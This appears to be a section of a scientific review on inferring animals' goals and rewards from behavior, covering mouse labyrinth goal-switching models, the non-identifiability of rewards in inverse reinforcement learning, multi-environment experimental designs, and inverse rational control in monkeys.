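Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid listing the combinations. Their method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many past steps matter. The network calculates the probability of each goal from this summary. PRISM then combines these probabilities with the mouse's actual move, as in the example with 0.07 and 0.27.

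To check that this captures gradual build-up, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent hits a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one and the agent's chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM's estimates followed the counter, and it predicted the agent's moves slightly better than Zhu and colleagues' method.

On the 238 stretches from the labyrinth, PRISM recovered water, home and explore goals. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL (closer to zero is better). If these figures are averages per move in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 percent and SWIRL about 48 percent. Choosing among four actions at random would give 25 percent.

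This lead may be partly an artifact. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step, and the resulting goal probabilities help predict that same move. If the test score is calculated this way, the input already contains the answer, and the score isn't comparable to SWIRL's, which uses only earlier steps to weigh the possible goals.

### Mixtures of reusable motifs

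*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* allows for an animal doing more than one thing at a time. A mouse can sniff while walking, and grooming its side may combine a grooming movement with a turn. The method learns a shared set of motifs, which are patterns over states and actions, from how actions lead from one state to the next. It then describes behavior as a weighted mixture of these motifs, and the reward as a weighted sum of them.

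In a simulated grid with nine different targets, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.96. In videos of mice moving freely in a cage, the method distinguished real movements from mismatched ones better than three other methods did, but the team didn't estimate rewards from those videos.

The team did estimate rewards for the labyrinth, but these estimates provide little independent evidence about goals. Before fitting the motifs, the team used SWIRL to divide the trajectories into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. They then compared the recovered rewards with rewards inferred for the same three categories, which they call "effective ground truth". Agreement between the two sets shows that the motifs can reproduce an earlier estimate. The team also drew up ideal reward maps, with reward only at the water port for water-seeking, only at the home cage for home-seeking,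 and spread evenly for exploration. Both sets of inferred rewards correlated with these maps at only about 0.4. The team reports a comparison with competing methods on held-out data for the filmed mice, but not for the labyrinth.

Most of the motifs served mainly one of the three goals. At least for navigation, mixing motifs seems to add less than it does for body movements.

### How many goals, and who names them

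In all the goal-based methods, the analyst sets the number of goals, usually after trying several. Analysts can compare the options by their scores on held-out moves or by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit but penalizes each additional parameter. The teams didn't always follow these criteria.

| Study | Recordings | Goals reported | What the fit favored |
|---|---|---|---|
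| Ashwood and colleagues | Labyrinth, thirsty mice | 2 | Score leveled off at about 2 |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Labyrinth, other mice | 2 | Best score at 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Labyrinth, each group | 2 | Lowest BIC at 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mice choosing between two spouts | 3 | BIC made 2 or 3 reasonable |
| Ke and colleagues | Labyrinth, thirsty mice | 3 | Score leveled off at 4 |
| Ke and colleagues | Mice in an empty arena | 5 | Score leveled off at 5 |
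| Sheng and colleagues | Labyrinth, thirsty mice | 3 | Score still rising at 6 |

Ke and colleagues say in their main text that three goals fit best, but their appendix shows a better score with four. Adding the fourth goal mostly split the "explore" goal into two similar maps, and they kept three for simplicity.

Sheng and colleagues give two reasons for choosing three goals. The task has two known events, drinking and going home, which leaves one goal for everything else. They also say the score plateaus from four goals onwards. But the scores they report rise from −0.646 with three goals to −0.587 with four, −0.546 with five and −0.521 with six. The gains are shrinking, but the total gain from three goals to six is 0.125, larger than PRISM's lead of 0.08 over SWIRL. If that lead is evidence for PRISM, the larger gain should count as evidence for using more than three goals.

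The researchers object that adding goals beyond the true number splits trajectories into pieces that nobody can name. That is a sensible reason to prefer a simpler description, but it makes the "true" number depend on what they can recognize. A mouse could well have a goal that people have no obvious name for.

Zhu and colleagues set the number of goals by hand, which they argue lets researchers choose how finely to divide behavior, according to their expertise and interests. In their experiment, only one of two spouts gave water at a time, and the experimenters switched which one once a mouse was doing well. Two or three goals fitted the behavior acceptably, and the team chose three for "biological interpretability". They named the goals exploitation, disengaged and exploration. Mice chose the correct spout in 86 percent of trials under exploitation, 64 percent under disengaged and 56 percent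 under exploration. The three strategies differ, but the names "disengaged" and "exploration" are interpretations of why a mouse chose the wrong spout.

Researchers name the animal's goal differently even when the behavior is the same. When a mouse returns to the entrance, Ashwood and colleagues call the goal "home" and Zhu and colleagues call it "tired", while the motif paper describes the mouse as returning to the cage for shelter. The trajectories are consistent with either fatigue or a search for shelter, but someone responsible for the mouse would want to know which is right, because a tired mouse needs rest and one seeking shelter may be afraid.

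The "explore" label is even vaguer. In dynamic IRL it appeared only in the mice that were not thirsty, and it was largely a reward for leaving the entrance. For the thirsty mice, a third goal map only repeated the water map. SWIRL's explore map covers most of the labyrinth outside the entrance and includes a reward of 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere. In the motif paper, "explore" covers any movement not directed at water or home. Sheng and colleagues write that their three goals match those found by both dynamic IRL and SWIRL, but the match with dynamic IRL requires combining the two groups of mice. The teams also overlap, so finding the same labels again is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups. Zhu and Boedecker worked on both inverse Q-learning and PRISM, and three of SWIRL's authors worked on the motif method.

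### Whether better prediction makes a goal real

The scores support the general conclusion that models with changing rewards predict mouse behavior better than models with fixed rewards. This held for both groups in the labyrinth. Inferring a particular goal from this result is much harder.

An apparent change of goal may only reflect the animal's direction of travel. These models usually define the state as the current node, without direction, but a mouse tends to keep going the way it was already heading, whether in or out. A single-goal model given only the current node can't distinguish inbound from outbound trips. A model with separate water and home goals can, even if the mouse is just continuing in the same direction. Ke and colleagues found that including the previous node improves prediction, as expected if direction matters. A fairer test would give the single-goal model the previous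 node too.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test in the two-spout task. They gave a single-goal model the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, the length of history that predicted best. Models with several goals and the same history still did substantially better, so memory of recent trials doesn't fully explain the mouse's behavior. The result doesn't show that the hidden states are goals, though, because a mouse could also alternate between two habits.

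Models with different reward maps can also predict behavior about equally well. Sheng and colleagues tried a variant of PRISM that modeled more explicitly the probability of one goal following another. It scored about as well, but its maps were less interpretable, and they kept the original. In their simulation of the frustrated agent, where the true rewards are known, a single-goal method predicted the agent's moves less well than PRISM. Yet its error in recovering values under the agent's main goal was 2.06, compared with PRISM's 2.40. That difference is within PRISM's variation between test runs, but there is no sign that the better predictor recovered these values more accurately. PRISM was clearly more accurate for the agent's other goal, giving up.

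The held-out moves are also a limited test. The teams set aside individual trajectories rather than all the data from particular mice or mazes, so moves by the same animals in the same corridors can appear in both the fitting and the test data. A good score shows that a pattern recurs in that setting.

The evidence for the water goal is stronger than the score alone. Dynamic IRL found a high reward at the port in the group that was thirsty and could drink there, but an ordinary reward in the group that couldn't. SWIRL's water-seeking stretches end at the port even though the model wasn't given its location. Because an experimental manipulation produced the difference between the groups, it is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the fitting. But the experimenters created the goal by restricting water, so finding it helps validate the method more than it adds to what we know about mice.

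No comparable check exists for the explore map, and recent work suggests that a map of rewarding places may be the wrong way to describe exploration. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) studied mice in a rearrangeable labyrinth. Their modeling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus explored less efficiently and learned later. If mice explore in order to learn, the value of visiting a corridor should fall once they know it. But a goal map assigns the corridor the same value on every visit, and changing the map's weight can only raise or lower the values of all corridors together. A keeper who took the explore map literally might give the mice a larger cage when they wanted one that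 changes.

Experimenters could test these interpretations by changing one condition at a time. If a mouse drinks its fill just before it enters, the water weight should start low. If the water port moves to another dead end, the high reward should move with it once the mouse has found the new location. If "tired" is the right name for the home goal, a rested mouse should take longer to adopt that goal. If the mouse is looking for shelter, a nest box deep in the labyrinth should keep it from going home.

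## Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Infinitely many reward functions fit an animal's behavior, even when an analyst knows its policy exactly, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and correctly assumes that its choices are soft-optimal. Experiments that change one condition at a time would therefore be needed even if the animal planned perfectly and was recorded continuously. Unknown biases add to the ambiguity.

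### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards these are. Under soft-optimal choice with β = 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is the action's long-run value minus the value of the state:

ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

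where E is the average over the possible next states s′. The analyst knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function can take V's place. Pick one number v(s) for each state, however arbitrary, and the animal's policy π is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The proof is short.

1. Suppose v is the value function for this reward. Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], which comes to ln π(a|s) + v(s).
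2. The soft Bellman equation then gives each state a value of v(s) plus the logarithm of the summed probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so the result is v(s), as supposed.
3. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so v really is the value function.
4. The soft-optimal probability of each action is exp(Q − v), which is π(a|s).

Counting the unknowns also shows that a policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In the 127-node mouse labyrinth, if the reward could depend on both the node and the turn, 127 numbers would stay free no matter how long the experimenters filmed.

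*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a policy depends only on differences in value between the actions available in the same state, so behavior doesn't reveal anything that shifts all those values equally. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and accelerations of a bird, so more detailed tracking doesn't remove the problem.

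### Constants and potential shaping

Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10 when γ is 0.9, and changes no choice. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The hen's episode ended when she settled, so an extra 1 per step would reward her for continuing to hop. The constant also matters for judging welfare. If the analyst can move every reward from negative to positive, the signs don't show whether the animal's day was good or bad on balance.

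The rest of the freedom is called potential shaping, a term from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The terms v(s) − γv(s′) credit the animal for the state it is leaving and charge it for the state it enters. Along a trajectory, each charge cancels the next credit:

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + … = v(s₀).

The total changes only by v(s₀), which depends on where the animal started, not on what it did afterwards. Shaping can therefore move large amounts of reward between steps without affecting the animal's choices.

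### A nest and a feeder

An animal lives in a pen with a nest and a feeder, joined by a door. At the nest, it stays or moves with probability 0.5 each. At the feeder, it stays with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Reward A sets v to 0 in both places, so each reward is the logarithm of a probability. Reward B sets v to 10 at the nest and 0 at the feeder. Under Reward B, moving from the nest to the feeder gives a reward of ln 0.5 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 ≈ 9.31, while staying at the nest gives ln 0.5 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 ≈ 0.31.

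| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the nest | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Move from the nest | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Stay at the feeder | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Move from the feeder | −1.61 | −10.61 |

Rewards A and B suggest very different animals, but they always produce exactly the same behavior in this pen. Under A, the animal doesn't care whether it stays at the nest or goes out, while under B it gains a great deal from going out and loses slightly more by coming back.

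Now suppose someone blocks the door, so an animal that tries to leave the nest stays there. Pushing at the door and staying put now have the same consequence, so only their immediate rewards can differ. Under reward A, those rewards are equal, so the animal would push half the time. Under reward B, pushing earns 9 more than staying, so the animal would push 99.99 percent of the time.

An AI system told to maximize the animal's reward would also act differently under A and B. Under A, the value of being at the nest is 0 whether the door is open or blocked, so the system has no reason to prefer either. Under B, the system would lock the animal in, because blocking the door raises that value from 10 to about 93. The animal would collect 9.31 on every push and never incur the negative reward for coming back.

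B goes wrong because it attaches the charge for the next state to the action of moving, which no longer always takes the animal where it used to. If the charge depended on where the animal ended up, a failed push would have a reward of 0.31, the same as staying, and B would again agree with A. But the record contains no failed pushes, so the analyst can't infer their reward from the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action. In that version, the reward for an outcome that never occurs in the original environment can be any number.

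### Rewards that depend only on location

Many biologists would reject reward B because attaching rewards to places seems more natural. The worm and gull models and the mouse goal maps also attached rewards to states rather than actions. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any reward based only on states can fit a given policy.

If the reward depends only on location, staying and moving earn the same immediate reward, so the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on the values of the locations they lead to. At the nest, the animal is equally likely to stay or move, so the nest and the feeder must have equal values. But at the feeder, the odds of staying are 4 to 1, so 0.9 × [v(feeder) − v(nest)] must equal ln 4, which means the feeder's value must be 1.54 higher than the nest's. These requirements contradict each other, so no reward that depends only on location fits this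 animal's behavior.

Restricting reward to locations is therefore a claim about the animal. If no reward of that kind can produce the animal's behavior, software that assumes the restriction will still return the map that fits best.

When the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest compromising by choosing the v that makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action, in the least-squares sense. For this animal, the result is the same as assuming that each place has its own reward and that every move subtracts a fixed amount. The feeder gives 0.55 more reward per step than the nest, and each move subtracts 0.69. This sensibly describes an animal that likes the feeder but is reluctant to move. It predicts that the animal will push at the blocked door one time in three, and that blocking the door makes the animal worse off.

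A reward that depends only on location may fit the behavior without being unique. In a maze of corridors, each step takes the animal from a junction at an even distance from the entrance to one at an odd distance, or the reverse. Adding 1 to the reward at every even junction and subtracting 1.11 (that is, 1/γ) at every odd one does not change the animal's choices. Counting "stay" as an action removes this ambiguity, because the animal can then choose between an even junction and an odd one.

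### Which uses the ambiguity affects

An analyst who only wants to predict how this animal behaves in this pen can use reward A or reward B. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) classify uses by whether all the rewards that fit the behavior would give the same answer.

For a soft-optimal animal, the ambiguity is not a problem as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, because all the rewards that fit its behavior rank every policy in the same order. A strictly optimal animal's behavior reveals less. If it takes all of its best actions at least sometimes, the rewards that fit have the same best policy, but except in the simplest cases they can rank the other policies differently. An animal that sometimes takes its second-best option reveals more, because how often it chooses each option shows how much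 better the best one is.

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from behavior is not guaranteed to give even the right best policy once the dynamics change. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the rewards rank policies as differently as possible. Two rewards that fit the same behavior perfectly can be at distance 1 after any change in the dynamics, even a small one in a single state.

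One example is a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behavior. If the floor dries out and every step right lands directly to the right, the first reward still gives 1 for that step, but the second gives −1.

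Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. If we add 90 to the reward for one step and subtract 100 from the reward for the step that must follow, the changes cancel when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.8, they leave a bonus of 10 for taking that route, and larger numbers in the same ratio would leave a larger bonus. This matters for any AI system that plans further ahead than the animal does. It also matters when researchers fix the discount factor in advance, as they commonly do, since Skalse and Abate show that a wrong guess can be enough to make the wrong policy optimal under the inferred reward.

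These worst-case results show that some reward in the set will fail, and the failing ones often look contrived, as reward B does. Skalse and Abate note that the problem is less severe if the true reward is probably simple or sparse and the method looks for rewards of that kind. But simplicity is then an extra assumption that the animal's behavior can't confirm.

### Picking one reward by convention

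Estimation software has to return a reward, so researchers adopt a rule that selects one from the set that fits the behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one rule from econometrics and another from machine learning. *Efficient Inference* uses the logarithm of the policy, which is reward A. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares. Economists often fix the reward of one action in advance, for example by setting it to zero in every state.

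Such a rule selects a single reward but doesn't guarantee that it is the correct one. The table shows several such rules applied to the animal with the nest and the feeder. All four rewards fit the animal's behavior in the open pen perfectly.

| How the analyst chooses the reward | Pushes at the blocked door | Value at the nest, door open | Value at the nest, door blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 everywhere (reward A) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
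| v = 10 at the nest, 0 at the feeder (reward B) | 99.99% | 10 | 93 |
| Staying earns 0 in both places | 98.6% | 6.9 | 42 |
| Each place has a reward (nest 0), and moving has a fixed cost | 33% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

Setting the reward for staying to zero predicts almost constant pushing, and an AI that relied on it would block the door, even though the setting looks like a harmless choice of units. Only the fixed penalty for moving implies that blocking the door harms the animal. That conclusion seems the most plausible, but it comes from what we already believe about animals and feeders, because the recordings support all four equally.

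Cao and colleagues make the related point that many maximum entropy methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic. Setting v to the same number everywhere, as reward A does, assumes that the animal's future is equally good wherever it goes. This is a poor starting assumption for an animal that stores food or returns to its young.

Restrictions with a biological basis are more useful. An energy budget might limit the penalty for a movement, or experimenters might know that the animal has no interest in an empty corner. The reward then has fewer free parameters, and some of the negative results no longer apply. In the extreme case where the analyst knows that only one transition carries any reward, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping. Skalse and Abate add that the true reward must belong to the restricted class.

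### Watching the same animal in several environments

The blocked door also offers a way out, because the rewards disagree about what the animal will do there. For any v, the formula gives

ln [P(push) / P(stay)] = 0.9 × [v(nest) − v(feeder)].

If the animal pushes one time in three, the left side is ln 0.5, and v must be 0.77 higher at the feeder than at the nest. Only the reward with a fixed penalty for moving fits this result, up to a constant. A few hours of observation with the door blocked would therefore rule out the other rewards, even though years of filming with it open could not.

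Cao and colleagues prove in general that if an agent has the same reward in two environments, its two policies together determine that reward up to a constant, provided the environments' dynamics or discount factors differ enough that no shaping other than a constant gives the same rewards in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this condition into a check on the rank of a matrix in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so an experimenter can test a pair of environments before putting an animal in either.

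When data are limited, a pair of environments can pass the check and still not be enough to tell two rewards apart in practice. Suppose the door sticks once in every hundred attempts instead of being blocked. The pair passes, but the animal would try to leave the nest 50 percent of the time under reward A and 50.9 percent under reward B. Telling them apart would take about 13,000 choices. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the wrong reward is the exact reverse of the true one. The wrong reward explains behavior almost perfectly in two nearly uninformative environments, then performs badly in a third. The paper replaces the yes-or-no check with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of rewards that each leaves undetermined.

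The newest work is about how to choose the environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose each new environment by how much they expect it to reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested this on simulated agents in 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and rewards on three of them. One version of their method did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100.

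The method often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An agent that can't reach any goal wanders at random through the open squares, which shows that these squares are all worth the same to it. Similarly, the blocked door shows what moving is worth to the animal when moving leads nowhere.

Villin and colleagues also tested how well the rewards carried over to 1,000 environments that weren't used to estimate them. The training environments were ten random decision problems with 20 states each. When the ten differed about equally, a reward estimated from just one of them had a worst-case loss of 18.2 on the paper's scale. Cycling through all ten cut this to 3.2, and choosing among them cut it slightly further, to 2.9. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, choosing mattered more. The loss was 24.4 with one environment, 19.6 with cycling and 12.6 with choosing.

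In both tests, copying the agent's behavior from one environment did better than estimating a reward from it, with losses of 15.1 and 20.0. The usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behavior therefore did not hold in these tests when the data came from a single environment.

Villin and colleagues show that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, collecting more trajectories won't remove the resulting error. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that choosing environments that constrain the reward in complementary ways gave better results in new environments than spreading the same effort uniformly. Both results come from artificial agents.

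### What the animal experiment would look like

The matching experiment would record the same animals in several layouts and fit one reward to all the recordings. The worm, bird and mouse studies did not do this. The worm study used three temperature gradients, but its model had the same states and passive dynamics on all three, so they count as one environment here. The rearrangeable labyrinth that Zheng and colleagues built for mice would suit the experiment.

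Blocking one corridor reveals only the difference in v between its two ends, so determining an unrestricted reward in a 127-node labyrinth would take 126 blockages, spread over several layouts. A second maze with a completely different layout could in principle provide all of this information at once. Combining a few blockages with a modest restriction on the reward, such as the same penalty for every move, is probably more realistic.

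Experimenters can't set an animal's discount factor, but they can imitate a lower one by ending sessions at random. If a session has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, an animal that has learned this should discount later rewards in the session by a further 10 percent per step. This works only if what follows the session is equally good for the animal wherever it was when the session ended.

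A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that doesn't change over time can be identified from how behavior changes as a fixed end approaches, if the available actions are varied enough and the reward at the end is known. The last step is like the hen's single choice between perch and floor. There is no later step to move reward to or from, which also makes simple preference tests easier to interpret than free movement. The hen's choice still can't show how the rewards in this pen compare with those in another, unless she can choose between the pens.

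All these designs assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes, which is hard to arrange with a live animal. An animal shut away from its feeder gets hungry, so its pushing may reflect a new reward rather than the old one. The experimenter could test it just after a meal and keep the session short. But the animal also has to know that the door is blocked. It probably expects the door to open in its first few attempts, so those pushes show what it would do in the old pen.

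## Separating what an animal wants from what it believes and how it plans

An animal that keeps pushing at a blocked door may be wrong about the door, or it may not mind pushing. To see how the two get confused, take the most plausible reward for the animal with the nest and the feeder. Each move costs 0.69, and reaching the feeder brings a discounted gain in value of 0.69. If the animal believes that the door will open with probability q, then at the door

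ln [P(push) / P(stay)] = q × gain − cost.

An animal that hasn't noticed the blockage expects the door to open (q = 1). Its expected gain equals the effort of moving, so it pushes half the time. An animal that knows the door won't open (q = 0) but finds moving effortless also pushes half the time. So does one that thinks the door has an even chance of opening (q = 0.5) and finds moving half as much effort as the first animal does. We can't tell from the pushes alone which animal we have, but a keeper would want to know. An animal that expects the door to open is trying to reach the feeder and would benefit if the keeper opened it, while one that just doesn't mind pushing may not be trying to get anywhere.

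Beliefs can also make animals with the same goal behave differently. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models two people who want the same thing from a robot but prefer different behavior because they disagree about how the robot can best achieve it. The paper recovers the same reward from both by assuming that each person judges a stretch of behavior by its reward plus the value they expect afterward. Learning the reward is faster when the two stretches being compared end in the same state, presumably because the expected later values then cancel out. An animal experiment could match the end states by offering two routes to the same place.

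Standard IRL sidesteps the problem by assuming that the animal knows the true dynamics. Inverse rational control drops that assumption.

### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, treat an animal as rational but not necessarily optimal. It does what would be best if its beliefs about the world were true, but they may be wrong. The experimenters know the true settings of the task but not the animal's internal settings, θ, which describe how it thinks its actions work, how noisy its senses are, and what it finds rewarding or costly. The method looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

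In the test task, "catching fireflies", a target blinks briefly on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop close by. There are no landmarks, and the agent can judge its speed only from optic flow, the movement of the ground's texture past it, so it has to keep a running estimate of its position. That estimate, with its uncertainty, is the agent's belief.

The estimation has four steps.

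1. The computer trains a neural network to steer well under every θ in a chosen range. The network receives θ as an input, and each practice trial uses a new one.
2. Nobody can record what the animal sensed, so the computer samples 50 possible sequences of sensory impressions for each recorded path and works out the beliefs they would have produced.
3. It calculates how probable those impressions and the recorded actions are under the current θ.
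4. It adjusts θ to raise that probability, then repeats steps 2 and 3.

The estimated settings closely matched the true ones in a test with 500 trials from a simulated agent. The agent came from the same family of models that the researchers fitted, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes a related method that estimates costs and beliefs from continuous responses to a changing stimulus.

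We can separate what an animal believes from what it dislikes only if the two affect behavior differently. For example, an agent that overestimates its speed might stop short of every target by the same proportion, while an agent that dislikes traveling might stop short mainly of distant targets. If the recordings include only distant targets, the two agents look alike.

### Monkeys steering to a vanished target

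*Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues, 2023) reports how well real animals do on this kind of task. Three macaques used a joystick to steer to a target that appeared for about 300 milliseconds, 1 to 4 meters away and up to 40 degrees to either side. They got juice if they stopped within 0.6 meters of it. They earned juice on 61.5 percent of trials and missed the center of the target by 0.41 meters on average.

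In the tenth of trials where the target stayed visible, the monkeys scored 0.94 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 when it vanished. Some of their error therefore came from losing track of their position, not from clumsy steering. They also tended to stop short of the farthest targets. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues attributed this to growing uncertainty about position, but a reluctance to travel could also produce it. Their study was about neurons and didn't estimate how reluctant the monkeys were to travel.

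Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, fit inverse rational control to monkeys on the firefly task, and the fitted model reproduced their behavior. In the fitted model, monkeys value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and they change how much they rely on vision when the joystick behaves unexpectedly. The conference abstract gives no figures for the quality of the fit or the uncertainty of these estimates.

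That uncertainty may be large. In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues used the same method on 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The models reproduced both groups' paths, but the groups differed little on any single setting compared with the uncertainty. They separated better when the researchers considered all the settings together and allowed for correlated errors, as we would expect if a change in a belief can partly make up for a change in a cost. For example, a monkey that seems to value side targets less may instead be misjudging its turns.

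Brain recordings can supply separate evidence about beliefs. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied rhesus monkeys that used a brain-machine interface, which turns neural activity directly into movement. They used that activity to estimate how each monkey thought the interface worked. The mismatch between this estimate and how the interface really worked explained roughly 65 percent of movement errors. Assuming the monkeys wanted to reach their targets, most of their errors came from a wrong model of the interface.

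### Any reward can fit any behavior

Inverse rational control lets beliefs vary but assumes the animal plans well given those beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an analyst could learn without assuming anything about the planner, the process that turns an agent's rewards into behavior. They wrote about humans, but the math applies to any agent.

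1. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). The analyst knows the agent's policy π completely. A planner and a reward fit the agent if p(R) = π.
2. Choose any reward at all, and pair it with a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The pair fits, so behavior alone rules out no reward.
3. The analyst might then prefer the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But some absurd pairs are very simple. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
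4. Any pair that fits can be turned into π by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The absurd pairs consist of π plus a short instruction, which puts them close to the minimum.
5. Now take the correct pair and reverse both parts. The reversed planner, −p, treats every reward as if it were its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the program. R and −R therefore fit equally well and are about equally simple.

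The hen that chose the perch on 88 nights in 100 illustrates the last step. If she follows an exponential rule that makes her take better options more often, the perch is worth 2.0 more to her than the floor. If the rule's sign is reversed, so that she takes worse options more often, the perch is worth 2.0 less. An AI that accepted the second account would take her perch away. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, for any policy an AI follows, some reward that fits the record gives it at least half of the largest possible loss.

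The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, because program length does. The result assumes a language in which operations like negation are short, but someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is about people, such as the way an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and the way cultures differ over what counts as rational. A worm's planner may be simple enough that this part of the argument doesn't apply to it, but step 5 applies to a planner of any complexity.

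More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the analyst knows the whole policy. New environments don't help either, although they can identify the reward of an animal known to plan well. A hen that hates perches and reliably picks what she hates would push through a weighted door to reach one, and she would behave exactly like an ordinary hen in any pen.

### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

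Behavior alone can't rule out the reversed hen. That takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about the reward or the planner that observation can't establish. Examples include assuming that an animal's choices are soft-optimal, or that a monkey steers rationally given its beliefs. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

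Physiology offers some of the best ways to separate what an animal wants from what it believes. A mouse will die without water, so if we assume that animals generally want what keeps them alive, we can reject any reward function that makes water bad for a thirsty mouse. Physiology also limits what an animal can believe. A worm without its AFD neurons seems to lack information about how fast the temperature is changing, so we shouldn't explain its behavior by beliefs about that rate.

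Natural selection can't distinguish the reversed hen, who pursues what she hates, from an ordinary one either, because selection acts on what animals do and both hens do the same things. To exclude her, we have to assume that whatever drives an animal's pursuit counts as wanting. That may be common sense, but it is partly a decision about how to use the word "wanting", and it doesn't establish that getting what it pursues is good for the animal.

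A more ambitious proposal is to take the reward itself from evolution, by assuming that animals want whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version in which apparent biases are optimal for an ancestral environment. They object that what humans want is certainly not the same as what evolution selects for. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) makes a similar point about animals. Behavioral ecologists predict what an animal will do from the consequences for its fitness, but they don't assume that fitness is its goal. They look for rules of behavior that would have had good results.

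*Irrational choice and the value of information* describes an experiment with starlings that shows why the objection matters. The birds preferred an option whose signals revealed whether food was coming, even though it gave food less often and they couldn't use the information. An analyst who assumed on evolutionary grounds that starlings want only food would probably conclude that they had misjudged the odds. But when the researchers let the birds choose directly between the signals, their choices showed that they knew the odds. They chose the signal for certain food over two signals for a 50 percent chance in 89 and 83 percent of choices, and chose the signal for no food over the same two in only 4 and 6 percent.

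The researchers' explanation is also evolutionary. In the wild, a bird can usually act on information about food, so valuing information would have been an advantage. Evolution helps to explain a goal that the experiment had already uncovered. Evolutionary reasoning seems more useful for suggesting what an animal might want than for establishing what it does want.

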